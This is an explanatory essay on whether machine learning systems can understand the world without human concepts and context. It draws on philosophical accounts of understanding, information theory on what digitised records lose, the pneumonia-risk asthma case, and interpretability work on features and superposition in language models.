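# Whether machine learning systems can understand reality without human-style concepts and context

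## The claim and the words it depends on

Machine learning systems are computer programs that improve at a task by adjusting themselves to data, rather than following rules written in advance as ordinary programs do. They recognise faces, translate between languages and hold conversations. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists disagree about whether such systems understand anything they process. One argument starts from the form in which the data arrive. Everything enters a machine learning system as numbers, whereas people seem to experience the world quite differently.

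The strongest form of the argument starts from the claim that people make sense of the world through concepts and context. A concept lets a thinker treat different appearances as cases of one thing or property. Context is the surrounding facts, purposes and situation that settle what something means or whether it matters. Someone who looks at a face sees it as part of a body, reads the expression for what it means between two people, and can also talk of "facing" an unpleasant situation. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, list these as things facial recognition software does not understand. The software receives a grid of brightness values, and it may find enough regularity there to name the right person every time without understanding what a face is. On this view, better prediction would never amount to understanding, because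 the two are different achievements.

Stokhof (2025) gives a small example of missing context in *On Travelling Concepts*. His watch reminds him every hour to stand up. It keeps doing so when he is ill, because it has no information about the illness and cannot work out what an ill person should do instead.

The argument combines three questions: whether turning the world into numbers loses anything essential, whether understanding requires human concepts, and whether good performance proves understanding. Answering one does not settle the others. A doctor can understand a fracture from a digital X-ray, which is a recording made of numbers, so a loss in recording need not prevent understanding. But the doctor brings concepts from elsewhere, so the argument then depends more on whether such concepts are necessary. A machine might group things in ways no person does and still handle new cases.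 A system could also receive a flawless recording and answer every question correctly by looking the answers up. There is no agreed test for whether a system understands. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who made that point in 2023 and then said he was comfortable holding that language models do understand the world to some extent.

### How a network learns

The systems in dispute are mostly neural networks. The philosopher Freeborn (2026) uses the example of a cat detector in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. A picture 28 pixels wide and 28 pixels high becomes a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel. This step is digitisation, which turns something in the world into a finite string of discrete values. Each unit in the network's first layer multiplies every number in the list by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total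 if it is positive and zero if it is not. In symbols, a layer computes max(0, Wx + b), where x is the input list, W the weights and b the constants. The next layer does the same to the first layer's output. The last layer produces a number that the program treats as the probability that the picture shows a cat. Everything the network has learned about cats is stored in those weights and constants, and any other information it has about them comes from what engineers build into the design.

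Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the error in its predictions. The smallest possible network has one weight w, which turns an input x into the prediction w × x. Suppose the data contain the pair x = 2, y = 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of that error as w changes is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising w lowers the error. Raising w by a tenth of the slope's size takes it from 1 to 2.6, which changes the prediction to 5.2 and the squared error to 0.64. A large network repeatedly adjusts billions of weights this way, without anyone writing a definition of, say, a cat into it.

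A low error on the training examples proves little, since a big enough network can store them. Researchers therefore divide their examples into training data, which set the weights, and test data, which are used only after training. Freeborn recounts a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave networks randomly chosen labels, so that there was nothing to learn, and the networks fitted them perfectly. Networks of the same design generalised well when the labels were real, so the capacity to memorise does not show whether a given network has memorised. But test data usually come from the same source as the training data, so a misleading cue that runs through both will go unnoticed.

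Language models learn by the same procedure with a different target. A program cuts text into tokens, which are mostly words and pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. The network takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The error is large when the actual next token had a low probability. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct token is already in it. Mitchell and Krakauer describe the method more generally as predicting a hidden part of a sentence, and the result as a statistical model of how words and phrases correlate. Developers can then train the model further to follow what users intend.

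Freeborn concedes to the critics that a neural network is literally a curve fitter. The cat detector, for example, joins many flat pieces into a surface that separates cats from everything else. Whether a fitted curve can amount to understanding depends on what understanding is, and the people who build these systems have disagreed about that at least as much as philosophers have.

### How the dispute arose

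For a long time, most AI researchers agreed that their systems could do clever things in narrow tasks but did not understand what they processed as people do. Unpredictable errors were the usual sign of this. Mitchell and Krakauer trace the change in opinion to language models with billions of weights, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Some researchers came to believe that these networks truly understand language and reason in a general way, if not yet at a human level. Their opponents answered that word prediction had taught the networks the form of language without the meaning. For example, a language model can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt a tickle.

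In a 2022 survey of language researchers, 51% of the 480 respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. Respondents had to decide for themselves what "non-trivial" meant, so part of the split may come from different readings of the word.

Test results did not settle the argument either. BERT, an early language model, scored close to humans on a test that presents an argument and asks which of two statements is consistent with it. Researchers then found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", hinted at the answer. When they altered the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to about the level of random guessing.

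Mitchell and Krakauer hold that human understanding rests on concepts, which they define as mental models of categories, situations, events and oneself that include causal knowledge. They ask whether it is a category mistake to speak of understanding in a language model. If it is not, they ask whether such models form anything like human concepts, or whether correlations on a huge scale could serve the same function without them. They judged that the systems of 2022 lacked robust versions of human conceptual abilities. Later systems need a fresh examination, but the same questions still apply to them. The questions also leave open the possibility, which neither side much favoured, that AI has produced new modes of understanding, better suited than ours to some problems and worse suited to others.

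### What philosophers mean by understanding

Someone who looks out of the window can know a single fact, that it is raining, without any idea why. Understanding, by contrast, concerns how things are connected, according to a commonsense starting point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) traces back to Plato and Aristotle. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to grasp those connections.

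An old view is that understanding something requires being able to explain it, and in particular knowing its cause. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* gives the example of a spilt cup of coffee, where understanding why it spilled, beyond knowing that it did, means learning what made it spill. But someone may learn from a reliable source that the moon's gravity moves the tides and still have no idea how it does so. Alison Hills therefore also requires what she calls cognitive control, an ability to work with the relationship and draw inferences from it. Other philosophers emphasize new cases. A car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and anticipate which changes in one part will affect the rest. Kareem Khalifa, however, thinks that the abilities involved in understanding are ordinary, and that normal scientific testing of explanations already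 uses them.

A machine could in principle pass the mechanic's test, since the test is run by presenting an unfamiliar engine and doesn't depend on what the mechanic is made of. Knowledge of causes is harder to attribute to a machine, because philosophers usually take knowledge to involve belief and disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring an internal representation with the right causal content instead of a belief. A machine could have such a representation, but whether training on observations produces one is a separate question.

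"Seeing" connections is ambiguous. James Woodward takes it to mean being able to answer questions about what would happen if things were different, which a machine could also do. If it means having a conscious experience, there is no accepted way to check for that in a machine. Some philosophers think conscious imagining matters to understanding. They point to the difference between reading that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and looking at a bowling ball beside a peppercorn, which shows the two to scale. But feeling that you understand something is not enough. Conspiracy theorists have that feeling, and the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift when they do not.

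Linda Zagzebski adds that someone who understands a subject must be able to explain it. It would be strange to say that someone understands the American Civil War if they could not say how its elements depend on one another. Language models readily produce explanations of that kind, but a reader cannot tell from the words alone whether they come from a grasp of the subject or from other people's explanations in the training data.

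A definition that covers most of this is that understanding a subject means grasping how its parts relate well enough to handle new cases. This leaves open what grasping consists of, and definitions of machine understanding differ on that point.

### Two ways to predict a falling object

Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and insist that anyone making a claim about understanding should specify both. The system could be a trained network alone, the same network with internet access, or the network together with the person who writes its instructions, and a conclusion about one may not hold for the others.

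Their central example is a pair of programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP contains a table of observations. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%, because the formula ignores air friction and the table records real falls. One scientist concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, because he thinks the score constitutes understanding, or part of it. Another treats the score only as evidence of understanding and prefers EQUATION because of what it contains.

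Chen and colleagues call the second scientist's view model-based and the first one's ability-based. The two views are closer than they look. EQUATION gives the right answer for times that are not in the table and LOOK-UP does not, so somebody who counts only performance will also favour EQUATION, provided they include new cases. Both views have problems. Defenders of the model-based view have to specify which internal properties matter and how to find them, and they have to account for a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. Defenders of the ability-based view have to infer a general ability from a finite number of right answers, which is less safe once developers optimise a system for the test.

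Some people want more than either, and may require subjective experience or a suitable history. On the history requirement, a network's category is about strawberries only if strawberries played the right role in its training. Chen and colleagues don't choose among these options, so their framework is useful for working out why two scientists disagree but not for deciding which of them is right.

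### Freeborn's definition

Freeborn does choose. He calls his notion systematic understanding and puts it in four conditions. An agent S understands a property p of a target system T to the extent that:

1. S contains a part, M, that works as an adequate model of some aspect of T;
2. M tracks p systematically, without memorising it;
3. appropriate "bridge principles" connect the terms of M to those of T;
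4. S can use M to derive, at least approximately, certain properties of p.

He illustrates them with a physics student who wants to know how many nuclei in a sample of unstable barium have yet to decay. The student's model is the equation dN/dt = −λN, which makes the rate of decay proportional to the number of nuclei left. This equation covers every moment, so the student doesn't have to memorise a list of readings. The bridge principles tie t to the laboratory clock, N to the expected number of undecayed nuclei and λ to an independent measurement of the half-life. Solving the equation then gives the number at any time. Without the bridge principles, the equation would not refer to the barium or to anything else in particular.

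Engineers build a machine's bridge principles, which are the camera and software that turn light into pixel values and the rule that turns the final number into the answer "cat". Freeborn therefore looks for understanding in the whole working pipeline, not only in the trained network. He counts a connection only if engineers have fixed it by the time of deployment, it runs automatically, and it contributes to what the system itself can do. Without these conditions, an observer could afterwards attribute understanding to almost anything.

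The ban on memorising needs a test, and Freeborn takes one from information theory. A hypothesis H about some data D captures a pattern only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

Here L(D) is the number of bits needed to write out the data in full, L(H) is the number needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to specify what the hypothesis leaves open about the data.

For example, a table might list a thousand pairs of numbers, with inputs from 0 to 999 in order and outputs of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on up to 6,996. Only the outputs need recording. Each fits in 13 bits, which can distinguish 8,192 values, so the table takes 13,000 bits. The rule "multiply by 7 and add 3" has 23 characters, or 184 bits at 8 bits a character. It reproduces every output exactly, so L(D | H) is zero and the inequality is 184 + 0 < 13,000. Measurements are rarely so exact. If each output may be off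 by one in either direction, each pair needs a 2-bit correction of minus one, zero or plus one, which raises the total to 2,184 bits, still far below 13,000. But if the outputs are drawn at random from the 8,192 possible values, there is almost certainly no short rule to find, and the best hypothesis is the table itself, which at 13,000 bits saves nothing.

The rule also gives 7,003 for the input 1,000, which is not in the table. If the data grow to a million pairs, the table grows to 23 million bits while the rule stays at 184 bits. Freeborn identifies memorising by this kind of growth, in which a model's size increases with the number of examples rather than with the complexity of the regularity behind them.

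One of Freeborn's networks has 4,481 adjustable numbers, or weights, and trains on 262,144 values of a mathematical function. At 32 bits per number, the network takes about 143,000 bits and the values about 8.4 million, which leaves ample room for corrections. For networks with more weights than training examples, this count is a poor guide because many weights can jointly encode something simple. Freeborn therefore refers to "effective" description length, which is harder to measure than the length of a written rule.

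Compression is not sufficient either. If most of the cats in the training pictures were sitting on sofas, a cat detector that responded to sofas would compress those pictures well. So Freeborn adds a test of robustness, which is that the predictions should stay about the same after a change in something that should not matter to the property, such as the background or the lighting.

### What the definition leaves out

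Freeborn deliberately leaves human psychology out of his definition of understanding. He does not dismiss psychological accounts, but he thinks they are badly suited to machines, which apparently lack the features those accounts describe. A definition that required those features would rule out machine understanding before anyone had examined a network. He also doubts that people typically rely on explicit thought. A physicist can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations, and a child can tell unfamiliar dogs from unfamiliar cats without being able to say how. Freeborn does not claim that his definition captures the everyday meaning of "understanding". He hypothesizes that the understanding machines have is fractured. For language models, he asks separately whether they understand language and whether understanding language gives them any understanding of the world.

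A critic may object that the definition is too easy to satisfy. EQUATION, a one-line program, seems to meet all four conditions for the distance that objects fall, once someone has connected it to a clock and a ruler. Freeborn can answer that understanding comes in degrees and that EQUATION has very little of it, about one property. This answer will not satisfy readers who find it absurd to credit a formula with any understanding.

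Stokhof also regards understanding as an ability, but as one of a connected set of abilities that includes responding, caring, deliberating and deciding. He thinks that the kind of bodies we have shapes what it makes sense for us to do. An improved watch that perfectly forecast how many hours its owner would sit could satisfy Freeborn's conditions for that property, but Stokhof's complaint about the sick man would still apply. Stokhof expects the concept of understanding to change as people live with machines, and does not conclude that machines cannot understand.

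Freeborn also mentions causal understanding but sets it aside, an omission unrelated to psychology. A model can therefore qualify by tracking which things occur together, without tracking what would happen if someone intervened. Mitchell and Krakauer put this causal knowledge at the centre of human concepts.

The robustness test also reintroduces human purposes, because, as Freeborn himself says, which changes count as irrelevant depends on someone's interests. The background should make no difference to a cat detector, but if a system is meant to judge whether a cat is in danger, the road in the background is most of what matters. The definition takes the choice of which changes are irrelevant as given, and with present systems people generally make that choice.

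## What is lost when the world is recorded as numbers

People's purposes shape a machine learning system before it is trained, because someone has to decide what to record. A microphone in a meadow picks up sound but not temperature or the smell of the grass. Stokhof's watch has no sensor for illness. This choice often leaves out more than all the later steps combined. The loss has little to do with numbers, since a diary or a painting also leaves most things out.

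### Sampling and rounding

Sound reaches a microphone as a pressure that changes continuously, and a computer can store only a finite list of numbers. The recorder therefore samples the pressure, which means measuring it at regular moments. It would seem that whatever happens between two measurements is gone. But by the sampling theorem, usually credited to Harry Nyquist and Claude Shannon, if a signal contains no frequencies above B cycles a second, then more than 2B samples a second determine it completely, including its values between the samples. With f samples a second, the value at any time t is

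x(t) = Σ x(n/f) · sinc(ft − n), where sinc(u) = sin(πu)/(πu).

The sum runs over all the samples, numbered by n. Each sample contributes a ripple that equals the sample's value at the time it was taken and zero at the times of all the other samples, so the curve passes through every sample. Every other curve that passes through all the samples contains frequencies above the limit.

A compact disc holds 44,100 samples a second for each channel, which is enough for frequencies up to 22,050 cycles a second, or hertz. People hear up to about 20,000 hertz. A tone of 30,000 hertz can produce exactly the same samples as a tone of 14,100 hertz (44,100 − 30,000), so nobody could tell the two apart from the samples alone. To prevent this, engineers filter out the high frequencies before sampling. A disc of a meadow at night can therefore sound faithful to a human listener but lack most bat calls, which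 are above 20,000 hertz.

The theorem assumes exact samples, but a disc stores each one in 16 bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish 2¹⁶ = 65,536 levels, and the recorder rounds the pressure to the nearest one. If the scale runs from −1 to 1, the levels are about 0.00003 apart, so rounding moves no sample by more than about 0.000015. Rounding loses some information, because two slightly different pressures can end up as the same number, but the loss is tiny. The error is about 98 decibels quieter than the loudest tone the disc can hold, and quieter than the background noise in nearly every recording.

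Coarser rounding can harm predictions more. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained two versions of a program that estimates a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. One version received measurements such as age directly, and the other received ranges that medical experts had chosen, such as 69–72 and 73–75. They scored the programs by AUC, the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. The expert ranges lowered the AUC by about 0.01, a small loss, whereas dividing planets' positions into bins has hindered networks that were learning to predict orbits.

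Some things, such as a chess position or the text of a novel, are already discrete, so anyone can write them as numbers and recover them exactly. A record can therefore consist of separate values without missing anything. It loses information when two different situations get the same entry, and this matters if the difference between them was important.

### Labels and tokens

Labelling a picture discards a great deal of information, measured in bits. In ImageNet, for years the standard competition in image recognition, each picture had one label from a list of 1,000 categories, which takes about 10 bits to record. A picture 224 pixels square, with three colour values of 8 bits for each pixel, takes 224 × 224 × 3 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits. A photograph of a child reaching for a pan might be labelled "stove". The pixels still show the child, but a network that learns only to produce the label can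 ignore her without error, so training does not teach it to distinguish this picture from one of an empty kitchen. Developers can reduce the problem by training on longer captions or by having the network predict hidden parts of the picture.

Cutting text into tokens can hide information without destroying it. The tokeniser for OpenAI's GPT-4 cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" and passes the network one number for each piece. A table can turn the numbers back into the exact text, but the network has no copy of it. The network has to learn spelling indirectly, for example from texts in which people spell words out. In 2024 chatbots often answered that "strawberry" contains two r's instead of three.

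By 2025, models trained to write out intermediate steps could usually get this right by listing the letters one at a time, which gives each letter its own token. Models that could run programs could also count the letters with a line of code. But soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users published exchanges in which it counted three b's in "blueberry", which has two. Current models still take in most text as tokens and rely on the same workarounds.

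Preparing text can also discard information. The "uncased" version of BERT first converts all text to lower case, so the country "US" and the pronoun "us" become the same token. The rest of the sentence will often still show which one the writer meant.

### What no later computation can restore

The difference between hidden and missing information has an exact form. Let X be some fact about the world, Y the record of it, and Z anything that a program computes from the record. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. If Z depends on X only by way of Y, written X → Y → Z, then

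I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

This is the data-processing inequality. The proof takes two lines. The information that Y and Z together give about X can be split in two ways:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z | Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y | Z).

The second term on the left is the information Z adds when Y is already known, which is zero because Z came from Y. The second term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

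When Caruana and colleagues plotted risk against heart rate in the pneumonia data, they found no heart rates between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Apparently somebody had counted every rate in that range as normal and entered it as 0. Suppose a patient's rate was equally likely to have been 60 or 110. Learning which it was would provide one bit of information. Since both rates are entered as 0, the entry provides none of that information, and neither does anything a program computes from that entry alone, however large the program. Other entries, such as temperature, might contain a clue, but the program would still be using only information already in the record.

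A program can still make a good guess about what is missing. For example, it can sharpen a blurred photograph of a face because faces resemble one another, but the detail it adds comes from other faces. If two people would have produced identical blurred photographs, the program cannot tell which of them was photographed.

The inequality applies to one fact at a time, so whether a loss is serious depends on which question someone later uses the record to answer.

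### The pneumonia patients

The best-known case of a serious loss comes from the same field. In the mid-1990s a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each measurement a weight and adds up the results.

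The researchers also tried a less accurate program that learned readable rules, and they noticed that one rule linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds, in slides for a talk, that asthmatics also tend to seek help sooner. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that had produced the good results.

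The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have repaired that one fault, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they worried that the networks might contain similar faults that nobody knew about, such as a low estimate for pregnant women if they had also received special care. They chose logistic regression for use with patients, even though it had also learned the asthma pattern, because they could find the weight for asthma and change it.

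Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets with a method that produces a separate graph for each measurement. The data set covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died, and described each patient by 46 items, including age, existing illnesses, blood tests and findings from chest X-rays. None of the items recorded the treatment a patient received. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The network of the 1990s had probably learned similar things about chest pain and heart disease, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract from a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-learning program had produced no rules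 about them.

More computing would not have helped, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that asthma really did protect people, and that 5% of asthmatics died whatever their treatment. Now suppose that 25% would have died at home and 5% in intensive care, and that all of them went to intensive care. The columns for asthma and death would be the same in both cases, even though the right advice about sending asthmatics home would be opposite. Analysts could have spotted the problem if the data had included a column for treatment, but they still could not have calculated the death rate at home unless some asthmatics had stayed there. As Caruana and colleagues point out, it is usually unethical to vary patients' care to collect better data.

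The case is strong evidence that a record without context can mislead an accurate program. It gives little reason to blame the use of numbers, because handwritten notes that left out the treatment would also have misled readers who knew nothing about asthma.

### Who divides the world into objects

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a list of objects and their properties is never simply a copy of the world, because dividing the world into objects is already an interpretation, which people make for their own purposes. His argument applies even to records with no missing columns.

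*Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux* (Toribio, 1999) reconstructs the argument from Smith's book *On the Origin of Objects*. Physics describes forces, fields and positions in space and time, but it does not supply rules for where one thing stops and the next begins, or for when to count one thing or two. Physicists need such rules to calculate anything, so they bring their own. Smith called this activity registering, which roughly means parsing the world, or taking it to be a certain way. He thought there is something out there, not made up by people, that resists bad divisions but does not come already divided.

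*Insanely Complicated, Hopelessly Inadequate*, a review in the London Review of Books, describes Smith's own comparison of a map of the islands in Georgian Bay, Ontario, with an aerial photograph. The map shows a definite set of islands, but the photograph shows rock at every height above and below the water, so the number of islands depends on how much detail one includes. A ferry pilot and somebody studying seabirds could reasonably count them differently. The review describes the same difficulty in medical records. Hospitals put great effort into making doctors use the same words for symptoms, but a word does not always stand for a well-defined concept.

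If Smith is right, a data set with a column for "islands" contains human decisions before any training begins. A researcher who then announces that a program has discovered islands makes what Smith called an inscription error, writing their own assumptions into a system and then treating them as a finding. Toribio's example is AM, a mathematical program that seemed remarkably successful. Its programmer, Douglas Lenat, later conceded that much of the success came from the mathematics implicit in LISP, the language he wrote it in.

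The pneumonia data fit Smith's description well. The zeros for heart rate reflect somebody's idea of what is normal. Most patients also have a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can reveal kidney damage, which can mean that nobody ran the test. Caruana and colleagues' program gave these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. In effect, the program was using the doctors' impressions, which appeared in the data as missing test results.

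The numbers given to machine learning systems often already contain human concepts, which is a problem for the claim that turning the world into numbers strips those concepts out. Durt (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Integration into the Human Lifeworld*, holds that AI differs from earlier technology because it processes aspects of the world that people have already experienced and understood. Language models are the extreme case. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Melanie Mitchell remarks that they receive the world "on a silver platter" as human text. She means this as a criticism, because she and Smith think the main task of intelligence is finding objects in the world, and a language model starts from what other people have already found.

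Raw recordings contain less human interpretation. drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) explains that Smith gave neural networks credit on this point. Early AI programs worked on symbols for ready-made objects, whereas a network that receives pixels has to find the objects among a huge number of weak correlations. Fazi's *Beyond Human* (2020) goes further, arguing that people would not and could not have formed the representations a network builds. To recognise a handwritten zero, a person might look for an upright oval, but a network learns to detect patterns of lighter and darker pixels in a grid of numbers. People still chose the label "zero", the camera and the three colour values per pixel, which suit human eyes, but nobody chose the representations the network forms in between.

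Toribio identifies a weak point in Smith's argument. Smith demanded a theory that takes no division of the world for granted, not even the one between a thinker and the things it thinks about. Yet his account starts from two regions of the world, one of which will become the thinker and the other the object, and this seems to be the same division under new names.

This criticism does not refute the more modest claim that many categories in recorded data depend, to varying degrees, on human practices. Toribio contrasts a piece of gold, which is gold because of its atomic number, with a queen in chess, which is a queen because of the rules of the game. A physical measurement can show whether something is gold, but no measurement of a carved piece of wood, however detailed, contains the rules of chess. To recognise queens as queens, a system needs other data, such as existing records of games.

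### Eyes, ears and second looks

People also receive the world through a narrow channel. The human eye does not respond to X-rays or radio waves, and its colour vision relies on three kinds of receptor, each responding to a broad range of wavelengths. A screen can therefore show yellow by mixing red and green light, which produces the same response in the receptors as a single yellow wavelength. The data-processing inequality applies to brains as well as computers, so a viewer cannot work out from that response which kind of light produced it. The eye also compresses what it receives, since it has more than 100 million receptors and the optic nerve has only about a million fibres. Nerve cells send most of their long-distance signals as separate, all-or-nothing pulses.

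So a critic cannot object to selection and encoding as such without also ruling out human understanding. Instruments can also register what people cannot, as X-ray detectors and microphones built for bat calls do. The critic can still object that someone else chose what the machine receives, for purposes that may not match the task. The pneumonia records supported this narrower complaint, but it also applies to human vision, which evolved under pressures unrelated to reading X-rays.

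A more important difference is that people can look again. The inequality holds only while everything comes from the one record. If Y₁ is a first observation and Y₂ a second, then

I(X;Y₁,Y₂) = I(X;Y₁) + I(X;Y₂ | Y₁),

and the last term is positive whenever the second observation adds something new. Someone who cannot tell whether a distant shape is a rock or a seal can walk closer, wait for it to move or ask a friend with binoculars. A doctor who sees a surprisingly low death rate among asthmatics can ring the ward and find out how it treated them. The program of the 1990s had only its table.

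Developers have now connected many models to search engines, file systems, cameras and programs that they can run, and a model can use the results to decide on its next request. Some requests, however, only re-examine what has already been recorded. If a model enlarges part of a stored photograph, it may recover detail that it first received at a lower resolution, but it learns nothing that the camera missed. A new photograph from another angle can supply some of that missing information.

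Going back for missing information also requires some sign that it is missing, and the pneumonia table had no blank "treatment" column to provide one. The researchers became suspicious because they knew from elsewhere that asthma is dangerous. A language model trained on medical text could raise the same objection if it treated that fact as relevant, which is a problem of context. With access to the hospital's files, it might then find out which patients had gone to intensive care, but it still could not observe how they would have done at home.

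## How a trained network forms concepts

A network receives a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge as brightness values and the words "the orange bridge in San Francisco" as numbered tokens. Nothing in either input indicates that both concern the same thing. If the network comes to treat them as cases of one thing, training must have produced whatever makes that possible. Whether the result counts as a concept depends on what concepts do for people.

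### What human concepts do

Theories of concepts differ largely in what they prioritize explaining. Prototype theory, which grew out of Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s, holds that a concept groups things by how many typical properties they share. This explains why people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and are quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit, findings that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) reviews. But if a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, still call it a dog. The "theory theory" explains this better because it treats a concept as something like a term in a scientific theory, so even a child with a rough understanding of biology can distinguish what an animal is from how it looks.

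Inferential-role theories define a concept by its part in reasoning. Someone who has the concept of a cat can infer from "Tom is a cat" that Tom is an animal. People can also combine concepts. They immediately understand "chairs that were purchased on a Wednesday", although there is no typical chair of that kind, and they expect a pet fish to be brightly coloured, although neither pets nor fish typically are. Both examples are hard to explain with the prototype theory.

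The philosopher Ruth Millikan emphasizes the ability to re-identify the same thing under different appearances, such as a cat seen from behind, heard through a door or mentioned by name. This ability can fail, as when someone mistakes a stuffed toy for a cat. Such a mistake is possible only because the concept applies to some things and not to others. People often form a concept from very few examples, as when a child learns the word for an animal after seeing one or two.

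Some philosophers conclude that a single concept has several kinds of structure, each suited to a different job. If so, a network could do some of these jobs and not others.

### How prediction produces features

Grouping and re-identifying are the easiest jobs to connect with training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains why a network that only predicts the next token would learn to do both. Writers refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, by its colour and as San Francisco's most famous landmark, in hundreds of languages. Whichever description a text uses, much the same facts are likely to come next.

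Suppose there are 500 descriptions of a bridge and 200 facts about it. A network that learned every link between a description and a fact separately would need 500 × 200 = 100,000 links. It would need only 500 + 200 = 700 if all the descriptions led to one shared internal state that made the words for each fact more probable. A fact learned from an English text would then improve predictions about a Japanese one. The shared state lowers prediction error, so training tends to produce it.

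Training to predict text also limits what the network learns. It will learn to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if the difference helps its predictions, and otherwise it won't. Some of the distinctions it learns have no human name.

Researchers call a learned distinction of this kind a feature, and they usually treat it as a direction. The state of a layer is a list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. Each weighted sum in the next layer in effect measures how far the point lies along the direction set by its weights, so the next layer can easily use information stored along a direction. The idea that networks store most features this way, called the linear representation hypothesis, has a good deal of experimental support.

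### More features than dimensions

If the directions that represent features all had to be at right angles, a layer could hold only as many features as it has dimensions. A language model seems to need far more. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the directions overlap slightly.

Take a layer with only two numbers and three features to store:

bridge = (1, 0), cat = (−0.5, 0.87), rain = (−0.5, −0.87).

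These directions are 120 degrees apart. A text that contains the bridge feature at strength 2 produces the state (2, 0). The next layer reads a feature by multiplying each entry of the state by the matching entry of that feature's direction and adding the products. This gives 2 for bridge, −1 for cat and −1 for rain. The layer then turns negative totals into zero, so only bridge remains, at the correct strength.

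A text about a bridge and a cat, each at strength 1, produces the state (0.5, 0.87). The readings are about 0.5 for bridge, 0.5 for cat and −1 for rain, so the two features that are present register at half strength. If all three occur together at strength 1, they cancel out and the state is (0, 0). Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once. Language mostly meets this condition, since a text about the Eiffel Tower seldom involves quantum physics.

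A space with more dimensions can hold many more directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. With 10,000 dimensions, it can hold at least 100 billion directions that are all within six degrees of perpendicular. The number also depends heavily on how much overlap is allowed. In 100 dimensions, at most 113 directions can all be within two degrees of perpendicular. Superposition explains a lot about how networks behave, though Beckmann and Queloz describe it as a working hypothesis that later research may overturn.

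### How researchers extract features

Because of superposition, a single unit in a network usually takes part in many unrelated features, and inspecting units one at a time reveals little. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each state of the first as a sum of a few directions from a long list. If x is the state, the autoencoder calculates the strength of feature i as

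fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

and rebuilds the state as

x̂ = a + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and training sets the weights wᵢ, the constants bᵢ and a, and the directions themselves. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the error in reconstructing the state. The second is a penalty for every active feature, and λ sets the size of that penalty.

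In the two-dimensional example, a text about a cat at strength 1 produces the state (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with the cat direction on its list can rebuild this state with one feature, for a penalty of λ. One with only horizontal and vertical directions can also rebuild it exactly, but it needs 0.5 of one and 0.87 of the other, for a penalty of 1.37λ. Training therefore favours the cat direction, even without labels for cats, as long as cats usually appear without bridges or rain.

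Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial language model. They trained three autoencoders on the model's middle layer, with lists of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any one token. The sums of active features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's states. About 65% of the features on the longest list were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

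### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature on the longest list responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and this feature had the highest average activation in every example they show. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. This suggests that the model uses the same direction for words and pictures. It doesn't show that a model can learn what a bridge looks like from words alone, because Claude 3 Sonnet itself could already process pictures.

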